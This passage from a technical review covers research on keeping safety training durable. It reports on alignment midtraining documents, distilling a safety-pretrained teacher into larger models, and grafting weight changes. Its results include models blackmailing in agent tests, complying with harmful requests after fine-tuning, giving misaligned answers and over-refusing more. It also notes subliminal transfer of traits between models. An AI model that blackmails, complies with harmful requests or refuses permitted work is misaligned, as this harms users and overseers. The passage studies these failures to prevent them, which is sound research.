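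The comparison also favoured the documents at the start. The model with documents learned from about 5.1 million tokens about compassion, while the other learned from only 0.19 million because it was trained only on the assistant's short answers. Since both copies had been trained on compassionate text, the closing gap doesn't show how much either one retained. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples. In a separate comparison, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8% on the same questions. If that is a fair baseline, most, but perhaps not all, of the documents' original benefit had gone.

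For this comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh added the documents to a finished assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this difference in order may explain why their effect faded so quickly. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion when they started from a base model, so the order is probably not the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning did not reduce compassion, the opposite of what Baines and colleagues found with the harbour clerk.

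### Why the results differ

The amount of later training does little to explain whether the documents' effect lasts. Tice and colleagues' documents still had a clear effect after training on more than two million conversations, while 164 examples reversed the effect of the Charter documents. What the later training rewards seems to matter more. The Charter documents lost their effect when the contrary examples concerned the exact decision being tested, while the constitution documents kept theirs when later training rewarded harmlessness. Baines and colleagues cite a study of constitutional midtraining by Cho and colleagues that fits this pattern. It found gains in several settings, but they were weaker when models had to resist pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

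Brazilek and Tidmarsh's results fit less well, because their later training had nothing to do with animals. But training can affect a behaviour without mentioning it. Their later training changed how the model answered questions in general, and the test consisted of such questions. The Python 4 models lost the omitted rules in a similar way, when they were trained on the same task without those rules.

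How closely the test resembles the documents also matters. The OpenAI results show this most directly, because the same models differed on Tice and colleagues' questions but not, on average, when tested as agents. Anthropic's documents affected an agent's behaviour without describing the test scenario, perhaps because they covered a much wider range of conduct and gave reasons for it. Giving models trained on each company's documents the same reasoning-focused post-training would show whether the difference between the two companies' results comes from the documents or from the later training.

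### Capability when the benefit is gone

Baines and colleagues tested general capability in GLM-4.5-Air after midtraining on 190 million tokens. MMLU scores stayed about the same. Instruction-following scores on IFEval fell slightly after training on either the Charter or the Coin documents, and over-refusal rose somewhat. The models' stated preferences also became less consistent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report no significant change on HellaSwag, but they ran this one benchmark only once per model. Kutasov and colleagues give no capability scores for their experimental models, and the reproduction of Model Spec Midtraining measured only behaviour and preferences.

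A small amount of contrary data in later training could easily remove the benefit of alignment documents but leave any capability loss in place, with no benefit to offset it. Only 164 examples reversed the Charter model's choices, but so few examples about trading crews would be unlikely to repair a general loss in following instructions. Baines and colleagues did not check this, because they measured capability only after ambiguous fine-tuning, when the benefit was still there.

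Heavy post-training may remove both the alignment benefit and the capability loss. That would fit OpenAI's results, in which the alignment effect mostly faded and capability scores did not differ significantly. The developer would then have wasted only the money spent on the documents and the extra training. The worst case is that post-training removes the benefit but leaves the loss. The late versions of Tice and colleagues' models scored 6 points lower on MMLU than the baseline, a loss that would not be worth accepting if the next round of fine-tuning erased their better behaviour.

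## Moving pretrained safety into other models

Later training can weaken what a model learned from alignment documents, and repeating pretraining for every model is expensive. Two papers from October 2026 copy the effect of a pretraining intervention into a model that never had it. One uses a small safety-pretrained model to train other models. The best of these complied with about 5% of harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, compared with 14% for ordinary safety training, and its general benchmark scores hardly changed. The other paper copies weight changes from a base model into its post-trained version. This nearly eliminated blackmail in a 120-billion-parameter model, but nobody has checked whether the effect survives further training.

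### The student writes and the teacher corrects

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the probabilities of another, the teacher. Usually the student practises on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text itself. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used this method with SafeLM as the teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on rewritten harmful pages, refusals and moral lessons. Training works as follows:

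1. The student receives a prompt of up to 256 tokens from SafeLM's safety data and writes two answers of up to 256 tokens each.
2. At every position, the frozen teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The researchers keep only the student's 16 most probable tokens and rescale both sets of probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

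If $p_l$ is the student's distribution at position $l$ and $q_l$ the teacher's, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{on}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_l D_{\text{KL}}(p_l\,\|\,q_l)\Bigr],\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

averaged over prompts and the student's own answers. Suppose the student has started to recommend tools for harvesting e-mail addresses. It gives 0.8 to a token that continues the list and 0.2 to one that breaks off, while the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at that position is 1.36. If the student moves to 0.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0.15. The student therefore gets corrections in the middle of its own bad answers, a situation that the teacher's careful text would rarely contain.

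### Keeping the student's abilities

A weak teacher could easily make a strong student worse. One safeguard is that SafeLM comments only on safety texts. Another is that it can only reweight tokens the student already finds likely. The researchers also mix in ordinary training on example conversations:

$$\ell=0.7\,\ell_{\text{on}}+0.3\,\ell_{\text{util}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{util}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the example answers. Dropping that term for a 3-billion-parameter student lowered its average on four general benchmarks from 51.1% to 47.4%. It also made the student's safety less durable, probably because the "utility" examples include two public safety datasets.

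A teacher model may still pass on unintended traits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences for particular trees and colours passed between different model families through sequences of numbers. Four benchmarks wouldn't reveal such a change.

### Results for a student of the same size

The first student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model with the same design as SafeLM. The table gives average attack success rates on four collections of harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The general score averages MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and WinoGrande before that fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

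| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, post-trained | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety post-training | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, taught on its own answers by a safety-post-trained model | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2, taught on SafeLM's answers | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, taught on its own answers by SafeLM | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |

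The improvement in the last row is real. The published percentages imply 990 requests, of which the distilled student answered 35 after fine-tuning and the ordinarily trained student answered 99. Distillation worked only when it combined SafeLM with the student's own answers. However, the version taught on SafeLM's answers also used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

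The absolute rates depend heavily on the test. In the original SafeLM study, the closest match to this SafeLM checkpoint complied with 20.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K, compared with 0.8% in the new study, where the fine-tuning may have been gentler. When Shang and colleagues used different harmful questions and a different judge, the rate was 21.4% for the distilled student and 38.4% for the ordinarily trained one.

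The student's general score was about the same as that of a model given ordinary safety post-training. Its MMLU and GSM8K scores were each about a point lower, and its scores on the other two tests were one or two points higher. There is no score for SmolLM2 without safety training, so this comparison would not show a loss that both methods cause.

The 20-point gap between the teacher, SafeLM, and SmolLM2 on the four general tests comes almost entirely from the amount and mix of training. Safety pretraining, which the paper treats as the likely cause of the teacher's low score, explains very little of it. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), Hugging Face trained that model on about 11 trillion tokens, roughly 18 times as many as SafeLM had. Maini and colleagues also trained a model on raw text with SafeLM's smaller token budget, and it averages 27.7% on the same four tests.

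### Larger students

Llama models split text into tokens differently from SafeLM. For example, "ammonium" is one token in SafeLM but two in Llama, "ammon" and "ium". Pairing tokens by position would compare different words from that point on. The researchers therefore used GOLD, a method that groups tokens covering the same stretch of text. It directly compares the probabilities of tokens in both vocabularies, and for the rest it compares only the sorted lists of probabilities. Without this alignment, the 3-billion-parameter student ended up less safe than after ordinary post-training (23.6% against 18.7%).

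| Student | Safety training | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.6 | 18.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Distilled from SafeLM | 1.7 | 11.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 0.5 | 16.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Distilled from SafeLM | 0.4 | 11.9 | 54.5 |

The evidence for the largest student is weak. Most of its advantage comes from a collection of 50 requests, which has the same weight in the average as a collection of 520. Over all 990 requests, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 130 after ordinary training and 104 after distillation, a difference of 2.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2.8.

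The Llama model's general scores are also odd. After ordinary safety training, it solved 19% of GSM8K's problems, while the much smaller SmolLM2 solved 32%. The shared post-training recipe may have damaged the Llama models or failed to bring out their capabilities. If so, matching the scores from ordinary safety training is weak evidence that a method preserves general capability, and the paper includes no unmodified Llama for comparison.

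The unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images and text, scored 75.5% on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered this to 64.6%, and distillation from the text-only SafeLM lowered it to 74.5%. After further fine-tuning on science questions, the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 33.3% in the safety fine-tuned model and 8.8% in the distilled one. But the distilled model was also trained on general visual examples, which could account for much of its better TextVQA score.

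Distillation doesn't always preserve capability. In another experiment, the student, Zephyr-7B, was distilled from Deep Ignorance, a teacher whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining text. Afterwards the student scored 31.3% on a four-option test of that knowledge, and fine-tuning on GSM8K raised this only to 32.0%. A model treated with a conventional knowledge-removal method started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3%. Before fine-tuning, though, the distilled student solved only 17.9% of GSM8K's problems, compared with 32.5% for the conventionally treated model. The teacher solved 10.6%, so it may well have lowered the student's score.

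### Copying a change in the weights

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, skip the teacher and work on the weights directly. They train a base model on synthetic documents, record how much each weight changes, and add the same changes to the post-trained version of that model:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta_{\text{post}}+(\theta_{\text{documents}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

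Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.62 after post-training. If training the base model on the documents lowers the weight to 0.47, grafting adds that change of −0.03 to the post-trained weight, giving 0.59. When the training data mixed the documents with ordinary text, the researchers subtract the weights of a control model trained only on ordinary text instead of the base model's weights. Baines and colleagues used a similar step on Gemma 4. Unlike distillation, grafting works only between versions of the same model.

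Grafting transferred beliefs well but behaviour less reliably. Grafted versions of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B put the chance that the documents' invented companies and people were real at about 98%, slightly higher than models trained on the documents after post-training. On a 100-point scale for the habits that the documents described, such as concern for animals, Llama's score rose from 27 to 42 with a graft and to 75 with direct training. Changes learned from conversations hardly transferred at normal strength. A Qwen model grafted with a change learned from bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, and 16% when the researchers tripled the change.

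Grafting also caused less confusion about what exists than direct training did. After direct training, Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% in the unmodified model.

Nutter and colleagues tested how closely a graft resembles real midtraining by running the whole sequence on Qwen3-14B, using 200,000 post-training examples and documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare. The control had no such documents. The last row gives the behaviour score, and the other figures are percentages.

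| Measure | Control | Documents in midtraining | Documents after post-training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 63.7 |
| GSM8K | 81.8 | 91.8 | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| PIQA | 80.7 | 85.7 | 62.3 | 72.0 |
| Over-refusal | 5.0 | 7.4 | 47.0 | 31.8 |
| Animal-welfare behaviour | 28.6 | 45.9 | 65.8 | 72.4 |

Here the graft did far less damage than direct training but far more than midtraining, which lowered the MMLU score by about a point. The paper describes the grafted model's capabilities as comparable to the midtrained model's, based on an average of other tests. On one of those tests, GPQA, the control scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the average partly reflects trouble with the test format. The graft also changed behaviour much more than midtraining did, and a weaker graft might have done less damage.

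Larger models lost less. The researchers took a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Cho and colleagues had midtrained on documents about a constitution, and added the resulting change in weights to a post-trained control model.

| After supervised fine-tuning | Control | Midtrained | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 37.0 | 31.5 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 83.1 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| GSM8K | 95.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
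| IFEval | 65.7 | 71.0 | 69.7 |
| Over-refusal | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The midtrained model had not blackmailed anyone before fine-tuning, so post-training undid most of that benefit. The graft avoided this because the researchers added it after post-training. They did not train the grafted model further, so its 1.2% result is not evidence that the benefit would survive more training.

A small loss in general capability can mean that the graft transferred little. One graft left the general scores of the final instruction-tuned OLMo 3 32B model almost unchanged, but that model never affirmed the documents' invented entities in its own answers. A directly trained model affirmed them 90% of the time.

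### Does durable safety have to come from pretraining?

SmolLM2 had already been trained on 11 trillion tokens before distillation from SafeLM, yet its safety then held up better under fine-tuning. Evidently, a model can gain some resistance to losing its safety training without a safety signal during its own pretraining. The kind of signal may matter more than its timing. Ordinary safety training supplies one correct token at each position of a fixed answer, while distillation compares 16 candidate tokens at each position of an answer the student was likely to generate.

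A competing interpretation is that resistance to fine-tuning must come from some model's pretraining, and distillation only passes it on. The student of the safety-post-trained teacher received the same kind of signal but gained no resistance, which supports this interpretation. The transfer was also incomplete, as this interpretation would suggest. When 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the distilled student was no safer than the ordinarily trained one, while SafeLM still complied with only 23.2% of requests.

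But the two teachers differed in more than timing. SafeLM was also trained on far more safety text, including the collections that supplied the prompts. The other teacher's safety training came from conversations and might not have carried over to prompts from web-style text. The experiment also didn't include a student trained directly on SafeLM's safety texts, without a teacher. If that student's safety were equally durable, the durability would come from the texts.

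Sam and colleagues' models allow a more direct test, because they differ mainly in when they began training on safety text. If the models that began early and those that began late made equally good teachers, starting early would matter little. A complete comparison would also include a teacher trained on the same text only after pretraining.

Even if the rival reading is right, one small model could be the teacher for many others, and each new student would need only a distillation run. By the earlier estimates, training SafeLM and preparing its data took about $1.6\times10^{22}$ operations, roughly a seventh of the compute used to pretrain SmolLM2 once.
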